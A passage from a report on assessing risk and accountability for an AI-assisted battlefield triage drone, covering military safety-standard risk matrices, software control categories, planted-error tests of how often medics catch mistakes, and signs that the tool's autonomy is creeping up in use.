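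The phrase "final judgement" covers both the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the outcome. The medic should have the authority because he may see something the drone can't, but he should answer for the outcome only to the extent of his knowledge and control. A usable rule would be that the medic answers for what he could see and had time to check, the commander for the conditions the medic had to work in, the maker for the software's performance and warnings, and the ministry for approving the combination.

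### Records to demand

This division works only if investigators can later establish who knew what. Before the tool goes into use, an assessor should ask for:

- **A responsibility map** that names an office-holder for each function, including those the software performs unsupervised, and states what that person has the power to change or stop.
- **Test results** that give the rate of missed casualties as well as wrong grades, in conditions like those expected, with proof that the commander and the medics received them.
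- **The approval**, with the level of autonomy for each function, the error rate that the approving official accepted, the conditions in which it holds and the date on which it expires.
- **Training records** that show whether medics have practised with wrong grades and incomplete lists.
- **The contract**, including who pays for harm, who must fix faults and whether independent investigators can examine the software.

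The assessor should also check what the system will record during use. The log needs the software version, the readings behind each grade, exactly what the screen showed and when, any loss of the radio link, and what the medic did. It should also include what else was happening, because a medic who accepted a grade after three seconds will look careless if the log omits the two other alarms and incoming fire that made him hurry.

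A log of the software's outputs would contain nothing about the man in the ditch. Investigators would need the original video to find out whether the drone had filmed him. The army therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep footage of wounded people, who may watch it and how to prevent the enemy from capturing it. It should also store a copy where neither the maker nor the unit under investigation can alter it.

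## Building and reading the risk matrix

An official who approves a tool accepts a particular risk, which safety engineers usually present as one cell of a matrix. One axis is nearly always the severity of harm, and the other is either the probability of harm or the amount of control the software has. The risk from the same drone can look quite different depending on which second axis is used.

MIL-STD-882E, the American military safety standard, contains a matrix of each kind. The tables below follow its original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The department amended the standard in 2023, mainly to cover harm to civilians, but none of the amendments, which Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, alters the matrices. A May instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026) for one of its test complexes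 still relies on the amended edition. But DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, so a later edition may change the tables.

### Severity against probability

The standard has four grades of severity. It also grades environmental damage, which the table leaves out.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
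| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

The matrix combines these grades with five levels of probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
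|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to under 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to under 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The percentages come from an optional appendix. A project may use other bands, but it has to record them. A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only if the hazard no longer exists. Training or warnings cannot justify assigning it.

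In the invented triage example, the tool that errs in 8% of cases leads to harm for 1.3% to 2% of urgent casualties, depending on how much it does without the medic, so all four versions fall in the Probable band. The tool that errs in 2% of cases leads to harm for 0.5% to 0.9%, so all four versions fall in the Occasional band. The bands separate the good tool from the poor one, but they don't show which level of autonomy is safest for either.

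If the harm is death, the two tools also get the same class, because the matrix rates both Probable and Occasional deaths as High. If the harm is a permanent partial disability, such as the loss of a hand, the poor tool is rated High and the good one Serious. The unaided medic, with 2.5% of casualties harmed, is in the same band as the poor tool, so an official who saw only the matrix wouldn't know that the poor tool was an improvement.

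A small change in probability can move a hazard into a different band if it is near a boundary, while a much larger change within a band leaves its rating the same. The good tool harms 0.89% of casualties if it only displays findings. If the medic wrongly overturned 3.5% of its correct grades instead of 3%, the figure would be just over 1% and the tool would move to Probable. The Remote band is so wide that a designer could make a hazard almost a thousand times less likely and it would still be rated Remote.

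The choice of exposure can also change the band. Suppose the assessor states the probability per mission with four urgent casualties instead of per casualty, and that harm to one casualty is independent of harm to another. The chance that at least one is harmed is then about 2% to 3.5% for the good tool and 5% to 8% for the poor one. Both tools are now Probable, although neither has changed. Over a campaign with 1,000 casualties, either tool will almost certainly lead to harm to somebody, so both are Frequent. If a matrix doesn't have to state its exposure, its author can therefore reach almost any rating by choosing a different one.

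The Department of the Air Force's instruction puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1, and concludes that a project relying mainly on a human check can't claim a probability below Occasional. If we apply that limit to the standard's matrix, a medic's approval could never bring a fatal hazard below High. Even this limit may be too lenient when people over-rely on a tool, since the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment missed about 80% of the tool's errors.

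The risk class also determines who has to accept the risk. At the Air Force's test complex, the complex's commander accepts High risks, a group or division head accepts Medium risks, and a squadron commander accepts Low risks. The complex uses three classes instead of the standard's four. It converts "Serious" in the standard's probability matrix to Medium but "Serious" software risk to High, so officials need to know which table a "Serious" rating came from.

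### Severity against control

MIL-STD-882E doesn't allow engineers to rate software by severity and probability alone. It says that the probability of a single software function failing is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data, and that software is generally specific to one application. A manufacturer that has sold 100,000 identical valves can count how many failed. A program doesn't wear out like a valve, but it may fail every time a situation arises that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody may know how often that will happen.

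This argument fits conventional software better than a neural network that grades injuries, because testers can count the network's wrong grades and calculate an error rate. But that rate holds only for casualties and conditions like those in the test, so the argument still partly applies when the drone is used somewhere new.

For software, the standard therefore starts with severity and the degree of control. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traces the control categories to a joint handbook for software safety that the department published in 2010. There are five:

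| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that affects safety, with no planned way for a person or another system to detect a fault and intervene safely in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; or displays information that requires the operator to carry out a predetermined action immediately |
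| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete; or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information for the operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware that affects safety nor provides information that does |

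Even a display can be semi-autonomous, because the operator may have no real decision to make. For example, standing orders might require a medic to apply a tourniquet whenever the screen flashes "severe bleeding". If the software fails to flash the warning, the medic does nothing and the soldier dies. The software therefore determines whether the medic applies the tourniquet. The OECD scale would rate the same display as having no action autonomy.

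The control matrix gives each combination a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how much work engineers must do before they can judge the risk. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. An index of 1 doesn't mean that the software is dangerous, and the standard states that this matrix does not assess risk. Smith's procedure uses the results of the engineers' work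 to reassess the original hazard.

The index determines a risk class only if the engineers leave the work unspecified or unfinished. They must then record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The project manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the risk.

*MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (Whitford, 2015) notes that category 4, "Influential", covers only "safety-related" information, which the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. A triage grade can lead to a death, so the drone doesn't qualify, even though the matrix has a cell for category 4 and catastrophic harm. A maker of decision support might choose category 4 by mistake because the operator makes the decision.

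Whitford asks anyone claiming category 2 to document how each failure would be detected and which independent mechanism would control it, and anyone claiming category 3 to document the redundant safeguards for each type of failure. He lists nine types, including software that does nothing, acts too late, or receives wrong data, and notes that the category can differ between them. On the drone, those three could be a casualty the software misses, a grade that arrives after the medic has moved on, and a mixed-up chest strap. A medic who looks at the casualty provides one safeguard against a wrong grade but none against a missed casualty. With further safeguards against wrong grades, the same screen might therefore qualify for category 3 for that failure, but not for missed casualties.

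### The international table for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a comparable table in 2014. It categorizes software by the state of the patient and the significance of the information the software provides. Category IV has the greatest potential effect on health.

| State of the patient | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
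|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action. Information that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, and the forum counts triage as an example. Information that only "informs" presents options or background without triggering immediate or near-term action.

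The patient column resembles severity, but the other axis measures how important the software's information is, not how much authority the software has. Two programs might diagnose strokes equally early in the same patients, but one waits for a doctor to confirm each result while the other alerts the surgical team directly. Both are category IV because both diagnose a critical condition. A regulator can use the table to decide how closely to examine the software, but a hospital still has to find out what happens if nobody intervenes.

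### The four versions of the drone in each table

The next table shows where the four versions of the triage aid fall in all three schemes when the casualty may die. The control categories are based on the assumptions that the designers have documented enough independent safeguards for category 3 and that the medic has time to use the veto.

| What the drone does | Probability: poor tool / good tool | Control category | Software criticality index | Medical category |
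|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays findings | Probable / Occasional | 3 | 2 | II or III |
| Recommends a category | Probable / Occasional | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | III |
| Acts unless vetoed | Probable / Occasional | 2 | 1 | III or IV |
| Acts without review | Probable / Occasional | 1 | 1 | III or IV |

The recommendation is in category 2 if the medic must act on it immediately in a prescribed way, and in category 3 otherwise. If the medic is tightening a tourniquet during the veto window, the third version belongs in category 1, because nobody can intervene in time. The medical categories are uncertain because ranking casualties is triage, which suggests category III, while dispatching a vehicle is an immediate action, which could justify category IV. The veto does not change the medical category in either case.

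The control categories distinguish the levels of autonomy fairly well, although categories 1 and 2 share an index when the harm is death. But they don't account for a tool's accuracy, so software that gets 2% of grades wrong has the same category and index as software that gets 8% or 40% wrong.

An assessor who treated the control matrix as a measure of risk could therefore make the drone more dangerous. If the good tool displayed its findings for the medic to act on instead of acting alone, the category would improve from 1 to 3 and the index from 1 to 2. But in the triage example, this change would raise the number harmed from 5 to 8.9 per 1,000, because the medic overturns more correct grades than wrong ones.

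Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, nonetheless recommend lowering the autonomy of AI functions wherever possible. They work on system safety for the US Navy, and they recommend this because engineers probably can't complete the work for index 1 on a neural network. Analysts can trace the branches in ordinary code and test each condition, but reading a trained network's code reveals little because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned numbers. Testing every possible input would take impossibly long. Under the standard's rule for unfinished work, such a network would count as a High contribution to risk, even if nobody had shown that it made many errors.

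Their test case is a fictional pair of robots that carry hazardous packages to one recipient. An image-recognition network takes over navigation near the end of the trip, and delivery to the wrong person would be catastrophic. If the network alone chose the recipient, it would be in category 1. If the robot couldn't release the package until a person had confirmed the recipient's identity from separate evidence, category 3 would be much easier to justify. Lowering autonomy makes sense here because the person has evidence that the network lacks and a wrong refusal only delays a package. It makes less sense for triage, where a wrong refusal can leave a bleeding soldier untreated.

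The standard's appendix also gives example criteria based on the number of remaining safeguards. If a software defect could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is High with no independent safeguard left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A safeguard can be either a device that blocks the action or a step taken by a person. The criteria don't account for how often the person succeeds, so a reviewer who catches 20% of errors counts as much as one who catches 90%. A second officer who sees the same screen shouldn't count as another safeguard, because his check isn't independent of the first, so the risk should stay Serious rather than drop to Medium.

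### A matrix for autonomous weapons

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, treats autonomy as one of many influences on severity and probability rather than giving it a separate axis. Its framework, borrowed from climate research, covers the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that could reduce the harm. The level of autonomy is part of the hazard, along with the weapon's explosive load, range, and ability to learn and to recognise targets. The framework can therefore rate a weapon with cluster munitions as more dangerous than an equally autonomous one with a smaller blast.

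They then combine severity and likelihood in a matrix, which they offer as an illustration:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
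| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The likelihoods run from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), although the original labels the axis with a percent sign. Reading them as percentages would understate the probabilities by a factor of 100.

The bands are much too wide for most safety work. All eight combinations of tool and autonomy in the triage example are in the first column, so each would be Low even if death counts as "major" harm. The American standard rates all eight as High. Under the paper's bands, a weapon with a 19% chance of causing major harm would also be Low. The authors call their thresholds preliminary, and anyone who adopts the method should replace the bands first.

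More usefully, they suggest adjusting a probability according to whether the knowledge behind it is strong, medium or weak. For example, a weakly supported estimate in the lowest band could count the same as a strongly supported one in the next band. The evidence for ATRACT is weak, because healthy cadets acted out the injuries and nobody has measured how often medics notice a wrong label. A low estimate of fatal errors would therefore move from the first column to the second, changing the risk class from Low to High. This is a reasonable warning to an official, though the jump is so large partly because the matrix has no "medium" class.

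Blanchard and colleagues don't derive a decision from the matrix alone. They also want to weigh how far a weapon would interfere with a principle, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants, against the importance of the military purpose. They set this out as a ratio:

(interference with the principle × general weight of the principle) ÷ (importance of the military purpose × general weight of that purpose)

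A high result favours protecting the principle. But they choose not to assign numbers to the ratio, because countries haven't agreed on any values and any choice could look arbitrary. The ratio is a good list of questions, but two governments could answer them honestly and get opposite results.

### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He compared the classes in a matrix with risk calculated as probability times severity, and proved that no matrix can avoid certain errors. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also put the larger of two risks in the lower class.

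MIL-STD-882E's probability matrix can do this even when the two losses are nearly equal. Suppose one hazard destroys $900,000 of equipment in nine missions out of ten, and another destroys $1 million of equipment in one mission out of 100.

| Hazard | Severity | Probability | Average loss per mission | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 in 90% of missions | Marginal | Frequent | $810,000 | Serious |
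| $1 million in 1% of missions | Critical | Probable | $10,000 | High |

The hazard whose average loss is 81 times as large gets the lower risk class. This happens partly because the $1 million boundary puts two similar losses in different columns, and partly because the Frequent band treats probabilities of 10% and 90% alike.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than useless when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, which is common in practice. In a simple matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise.

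| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Hazard B is the greatest risk of the three, but it is the only one the matrix rates low. Someone who used the matrix to pick the greater risk between A and B would always be wrong, so they would do better tossing a coin.

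Defenders of matrices can answer that the product of probability and severity isn't always the right standard. According to the Department of the Air Force's instruction, its matrix deliberately departs from proportion to reflect an aversion to hazards. An army might reasonably prefer ten accidents that each injure one soldier to a single accident that kills a whole unit, even if the expected harm is the same. That would justify some of the differences Cox found, but not the equipment example, where the losses are nearly equal and one is 90 times as likely as the other.

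A more practical defence is that people often have to decide before anyone can calculate a reliable product of severity and probability. A matrix makes them state how severe and how likely they think the harm is, and it identifies who must sign. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge serious criticism of matrices but still consider them effective for choosing safeguards if their designers refine them. They mention continuous scales with uncertainty bands, which would remove the sudden jump at 1% or at $1 million.

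Cox's objections show that hazards shouldn't be ranked by risk class when better numbers exist, but they don't rule out using a class to decide how senior the approving official should be. The matrix should therefore come with the estimates used to build it, and anyone comparing two tools should compare those estimates.

### A form for the approving official

A usable form puts the class next to the information that each matrix doesn't show. It should cover one hazard at one level of autonomy, because the catch rate for wrong grades doesn't apply to missed casualties. The example below uses invented trial results for the version of the drone that recommends a category.

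| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard and exposure | The medic acts on a grade that is too low; per urgent casualty |
| Severity | Catastrophic (death) |
| Probability range | 0.8% to 3.9%, compared with 2.5% for a medic without the drone |
| Stated level | No action autonomy (OECD) in choosing whom to treat |
| Level in use | In 80 of 200 trial decisions, the medic accepted the category without looking at the casualty or the video |
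| Catch rate | 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%, from 40 planted errors |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: simulated casualties, and error rates from other tools |
| Class (MIL-STD-882E) | High across the whole range |
| Accountability condition | Not met: nobody has the power to withdraw the drone if it performs badly |

The probability range comes from the formula for the risk per case. The lower end of the range combines a 2% error rate with a 45% catch rate, and the upper end combines a 17.2% error rate with an 18% catch rate. The error rates are the extremes from the review of triage tools in primary care. Both ends assume that the medic overturns 2% of correct grades and that a quarter of wrong decisions lead to a death. Combining the extremes probably makes the range too wide, but a single figure would hide the possibility that using the drone is worse than having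 no drone.

The matrix needs a separate entry for the level of autonomy in actual use. In the invented trial, the medic did no real checking in 40% of decisions. A control category based on the documents would not reflect this, nor would a catch rate measured only with medics who knew the researchers were testing them.

If nobody has measured the catch rate, whoever fills in the form should say so and use the inexperienced radiologists' 20% instead of leaving the entry blank. A trial with few planted errors also needs a wide interval. The interval in the example is calculated as if the 40 errors were independent, so it would be too narrow if the same two medics had faced all of them.

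Accountability should be a pass-or-fail condition. The project passes if somebody has the power to stop each function and the records that an assessor should demand are complete. Otherwise, the official should withhold approval, whatever the risk class.

Scoring accountability from 0 to 1 and multiplying the risk by a lower factor when the score is good would understate the harm. If good records halved a 3.9% risk on paper, the same number of soldiers would still die. A very accurate tool could also win approval even though nobody would be accountable for the deaths it caused. Blanchard and colleagues list effective liability rules among the measures that reduce risk, and such rules may well make a manufacturer more careful. But any resulting improvement will appear in the measured error rate, so a separate accountability factor would count it twice.

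When reading the form, the official first checks the accountability condition and sends the form back if the project fails it. Next he compares the probability range with the unaided medic's 2.5%. In the example, the range includes values both above and below 2.5%, so the trial hasn't shown that the drone helps. He uses the class only to find out whether he is senior enough to accept the risk. For a High risk under MIL-STD-882E, he also needs the formal agreement of someone who represents the medics.

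## Choosing safeguards and checking that the level has not changed

An official who sees a High risk on the form can accept it, refuse the tool, or ask for a safeguard and a new estimate. The risk class is a poor guide to which safeguard to ask for. In the invented triage example, the drone that recommends a category and errs in 8% of cases harms 14.6 of 1,000 urgent casualties. If the harm is death, the risk stays High until that number falls below one in 1,000. Even a medic who caught every error would harm 4.6 casualties by overturning correct grades. The official therefore has to compare safeguards by how much each would lower the risk, R = h × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o].

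### What each safeguard changes

All the figures in the table are invented and start from the 14.6.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Example | Harmed per 1,000 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | e | The medic works alone under trees, where a fifth of the casualties lie and the tool errs in 28% of cases | 11.9 | More work for the medic |
| Lower the level | c and o | The screen shows findings without a recommended category | 12.9 | Two minutes per casualty instead of half a minute |
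| Add independent information | c | The medic checks for bleeding before seeing the grade, which raises the catch rate to 70% | 10.6 | Time, and exposure to fire |
| Improve the tool | e | The error rate falls to 4% | 9.8 | Money, months of work and new tests |
| Check again later | h | A second check lowers the chance that a wrong decision does harm from 25% to 15% | 8.8 | The casualties must stay within reach |
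| Refuse the tool | Replaces e, c and o with the medic's own error rate | The medic errs in 10% of cases | 25.0 | Whatever the tool would have prevented |

Narrowing the scope helps only where the tool does worse than the unaided medic, which at these rates happens when the tool errs in more than about 17% of cases. If the tool erred in 15% of cases under the trees, withdrawing it there would harm more people. A targeting tool with a narrower scope might nominate rocket launchers but never individual people.

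Lowering the level looks better in the table than it would be in practice, because the table leaves out the harm from waiting. If each minute of delay harms five more casualties, as before, the extra minute and a half harms another 7.5, far more than the 1.7 spared by lowering the level.

Improving the tool can make its remaining errors harder to catch. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, according to laboratory studies reviewed in *The message matters*, a paper on software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. If halving the drone's error rate also cut the medic's catch rate from 50% to 30%, 11.8 casualties would be harmed instead of 9.8. The better tool would still be worth having, but an assessor who assumed the medic still caught 50% of errors would overstate the gain.

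Training medics to be less trusting costs little, but MIL-STD-882E puts training and procedures last in its order of preference, after removing the hazard, changing the design, adding protective devices and adding warnings. That order suits over-reliance well, because doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

### Levels of rigor

Some of the work of improving a tool happens before anyone uses it. The software criticality index determines how much checking the software needs, which the US armed services call its "level of rigor". Level 1 is the most demanding. The standard describes this work only in outline. The services' software safety authorities turned the outline into a list of tasks in JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). These are some of them:

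| Task | Required at levels |
|---|---|
| Link each safety requirement to the hazard it addresses | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Test the individual units of code | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Run every statement in the code during tests | 3, 2, 1 |
| Repeat all the tests of any safety function that has changed | 3, 2, 1 |
| Review the user interface for safety problems | 2, 1 |
| Test the response to abnormal inputs and failures | 2, 1 |
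| Inspect safety-critical code line by line for faults | 1 |

The interface review matters most for decision support, because the screen determines what a medic can check. If a maker wrongly classifies the drone's software as "influential", its index for a fatal hazard is 3, and the list of safeguards no longer includes the interface review or the tests of abnormal inputs.

The buyer and the developer may also agree to drop tasks if they justify each change. JS-SSA warns that cuts made for budget or schedule will probably leave more risk in the system, and says the people who accept risks should be told about those cuts.

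Running every statement in a neural network's code reveals almost nothing about whether its grades are right, because a single video clip can run them all. The design, coding and testing tasks are more useful for the software around the network, such as the part that matches chest straps to soldiers. None of these tasks measures how often an operator catches the software's errors, so the project has to measure that separately.

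### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Many airports already run a test of this kind. Software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of real bags, and records whether the screener reports them. Real bombs are so rare that nobody could otherwise measure how many a screener would find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected items. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their score falls below a minimum.

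A triage project could do the same in an exercise by showing "mild" for a casualty with severe bleeding and counting how often the medic corrects it. It should count corrections separately for wrong grades, swapped chest straps and missing casualties, because a medic may be good at noticing one kind of error and bad at noticing another. It should also count how often the medic overturns correct grades, because a medic who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

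Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. If medics catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. With the tool's error rate at 8%, the formula gives between 11.8 and 17.4 people harmed per 1,000 over that interval. Both figures are well below the 25 per 1,000 for an unaided medic, so 50 planted errors would be enough to compare medics using the tool with unaided medics. Choosing between two similar screen designs would take many more, since halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors.

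A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If medics miss none of 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%.

Bad imitations can make the result misleading. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images and found, after correcting for how the images were chosen, that 34% looked unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may score well without getting any better at finding bombs. The best source of planted errors for the drone is therefore its own mistakes from earlier tests.

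Planting too many errors also distorts the result. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But a short trial full of errors probably overstates how many errors people will catch in ordinary work.

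The test takes longer when planted errors are rare. The cases that Evans and colleagues added raised the share of mammograms with cancer at the hospital only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. A triage project that planted one error in every 100 grades would need 5,000 grades to plant 50. It would have to pool the results of many medics, as Evans and colleagues did with the radiologists, and would learn little about any one medic.

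### Planting errors without harming anyone

Evans and colleagues could plant cases in live care because the patients in them were fictitious. They gave each old mammogram a false name and number, and prevented the radiologists' conclusions from becoming official reports. The radiologists had consented in writing, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. Real patients lost only the few minutes their radiologist spent on a planted case. Likewise, an airport screener who misses a projected image of a gun endangers nobody.

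Both tests add a fictitious case without changing the results of real ones. Changing a real casualty's grade from "severe" to "mild" would be indefensible, because a medic who believed it might let the man die. Adding an imaginary casualty is hardly better on a battlefield, where the medic might run through gunfire to reach him. If a fictitious name were added to a live target list, only a software block would prevent an attack on whoever happened to be at the address. Armies should therefore test officers on copies of old lists, using computers that are not connected to any weapon.

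Triage tools can be tested in simulation instead. Lee and colleagues plan to evaluate ATRACT with simulated casualty events and user trials. They suggest setting thresholds in advance for how long triage takes, how accurate the system is for different kinds of wound, and the operator's workload. There should also be a threshold for the catch rate.

Participants in a simulation know they are being watched, which may make them more careful. Armies can reduce this effect by planting errors in routine exercises, with medics agreeing to the practice in general but not knowing the dates. They can also check whether the tool would still be acceptable if medics caught fewer errors than they did in the simulation. In the mammography study, radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. Nobody knows whether that ratio applies to medics, but a tool that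 is safe only if they catch errors as often as in the simulation has little safety margin.

### Signs that the level in use has risen

A tool can pass all these tests and still gain authority later without anyone deciding that it should. Lee and colleagues call the gradual displacement of human judgement "operator removal" and want training to cover it. Training won't be enough if the cause is a shortage of medics, so someone outside the unit should also review the logs.

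| Sign | What to log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter review times | Seconds per decision, and whether the medic opened the video | Practice |
| Vanishing overrides | Share of outputs that people change | A better tool |
| Growing caseloads | Cases per person per hour | Simpler cases |
| New functions after an update | Every change in what the software does or who receives its output | None: rate the functions again |

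Overrides are the most informative of these, because their number limits how high the catch rate can be. At the rates assumed in the example, a medic would change about 58 of 1,000 grades, 40 that were wrong and 18 that were right. If the log shows only ten changes, he can have caught at most ten of the drone's 80 errors, or 12.5%. This method requires no planted errors, but somebody still has to check a random sample of grades to see whether the drone's error rate is still 8%.

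A heavier caseload can raise the level of autonomy in use, even when medics are as conscientious as before. A medic with four casualties to assess in ten minutes has 150 seconds for each. If commanders see how well the drone works and give him 12 casualties in the same time, he has 50 seconds for each. The same thing happens when a hospital buys software to help its radiologists and then leaves the next vacancy unfilled.

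A software update can change the level of autonomy. For example, a new version might select the top casualty on the list in advance, so that the medic only has to tap "confirm", or it might start sending grades to the command post. JS-SSA's list requires a safety review of every proposed engineering change, whatever the software's level of rigor. That review should include the table of functions, because an update can work as its designers intended and still give the software more authority.

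### When the purpose changes

People can also use a tool for a new purpose without changing its level of autonomy, such as using the triage drone for surveillance or targeting. Lee and colleagues compare this risk to the case of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot intended for inspecting dangerous places, which others later used for general surveillance and police patrols. In their view, Spot lacked built-in limits that would have prevented this, such as software confining it to hazardous sites.

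The legal consequences are more serious for the drone, which could lose its protection under the Geneva Conventions. Before it does, the enemy must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. A 1977 protocol that binds Britain prohibits medical aircraft from collecting or transmitting intelligence and, in contested areas, from searching for the wounded unless the enemy has agreed. Lawyers could dispute whether a drone that carries no patients counts as a medical aircraft, so ATRACT's protection might be weak even if nobody misused it.

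Enemy soldiers on the ground can't tell who is watching a drone's video. If an artillery unit used the video once, they would have a reason to shoot at every similar drone, including those still looking for the wounded. The risk assessment for triage would also no longer apply, because h would have to include the people the artillery might kill.

The project should therefore record the tool's purpose and who receives its output alongside its level of autonomy, and treat any new recipient as a new use that needs approval. Lee and colleagues also recommend technical limits, such as confining the drone to set areas, and long-term monitoring of how people use it. Encrypting the video so that only medical staff can open it would help, though a commander could still order a medic to describe it.

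### Raising the level, and lowering it again

Sometimes people will have good reason to propose a higher level of autonomy. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected questions to ask before handing a decision to a machine in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy. They drew 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including some by campaigners against autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and untestable concerns, they sorted the remaining 565 into 13 dimensions. CNA (2021), the research organisation that published the study, suggests that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

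The right-hand column adapts each dimension to a proposal that the drone send a vehicle unless the medic objects.

| Dimension | Question for the drone |
|---|---|
| Standard terms and concepts | Do the designers, commanders and medics mean the same thing by "Level 3"? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Is a named person answerable for every function at every moment? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can the commander turn this function down without switching off the others? |
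| Necessity of autonomy | Does sending vehicles sooner save more people than the extra errors harm? |
| Command and control | What does the vehicle do if the radio link fails, and who can recall it? |
| Protected persons and objects | Could anyone use the output to attack people? |
| Logs before operation | Can investigators trace the data, software and hardware from design to delivery? |
| Logs during operation | Would the records show what the medic saw and when? |
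| Human-machine teaming | Does the medic still make the judgements that he makes better than the software? |
| Adequacy of tests | Did the tests include darkness, woodland, smoke and swapped chest straps? |
| Training and education | Do medics and commanders know how the software fails? |
| Duration and area of the mission | Will the weather, the front line or the kind of casualty change before the mission ends? |
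| Civil and natural rights | Is the software equally accurate for people of every skin tone, and for civilians without chest straps? |

A "no" doesn't automatically rule out the higher level. Stumborg and colleagues intend each "no" to reveal a risk that somebody must then reduce, accept, or avoid by not using the system, though not using it may create other risks. They deliberately left the questions unranked because their importance depends on the operation. An official therefore shouldn't decide by counting answers, since twelve good ones can't make up for being unable to recall a vehicle.

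It is best to ask first whether the higher level of autonomy is necessary, because the answer can settle whether to use it. In the triage example, when harm from waiting is counted and the tool's error rate is below about 5%, the version that acts unless vetoed harms fewer people than the version that only recommends. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, testers would need to see the tool grade about 60 urgent casualties, all correctly. They would also have to measure how many errors medics catch during the veto window, because the 5% threshold depends on an invented catch rate of 15%. For a tool that nominates people to attack, time saved shouldn't offset harm to civilians.

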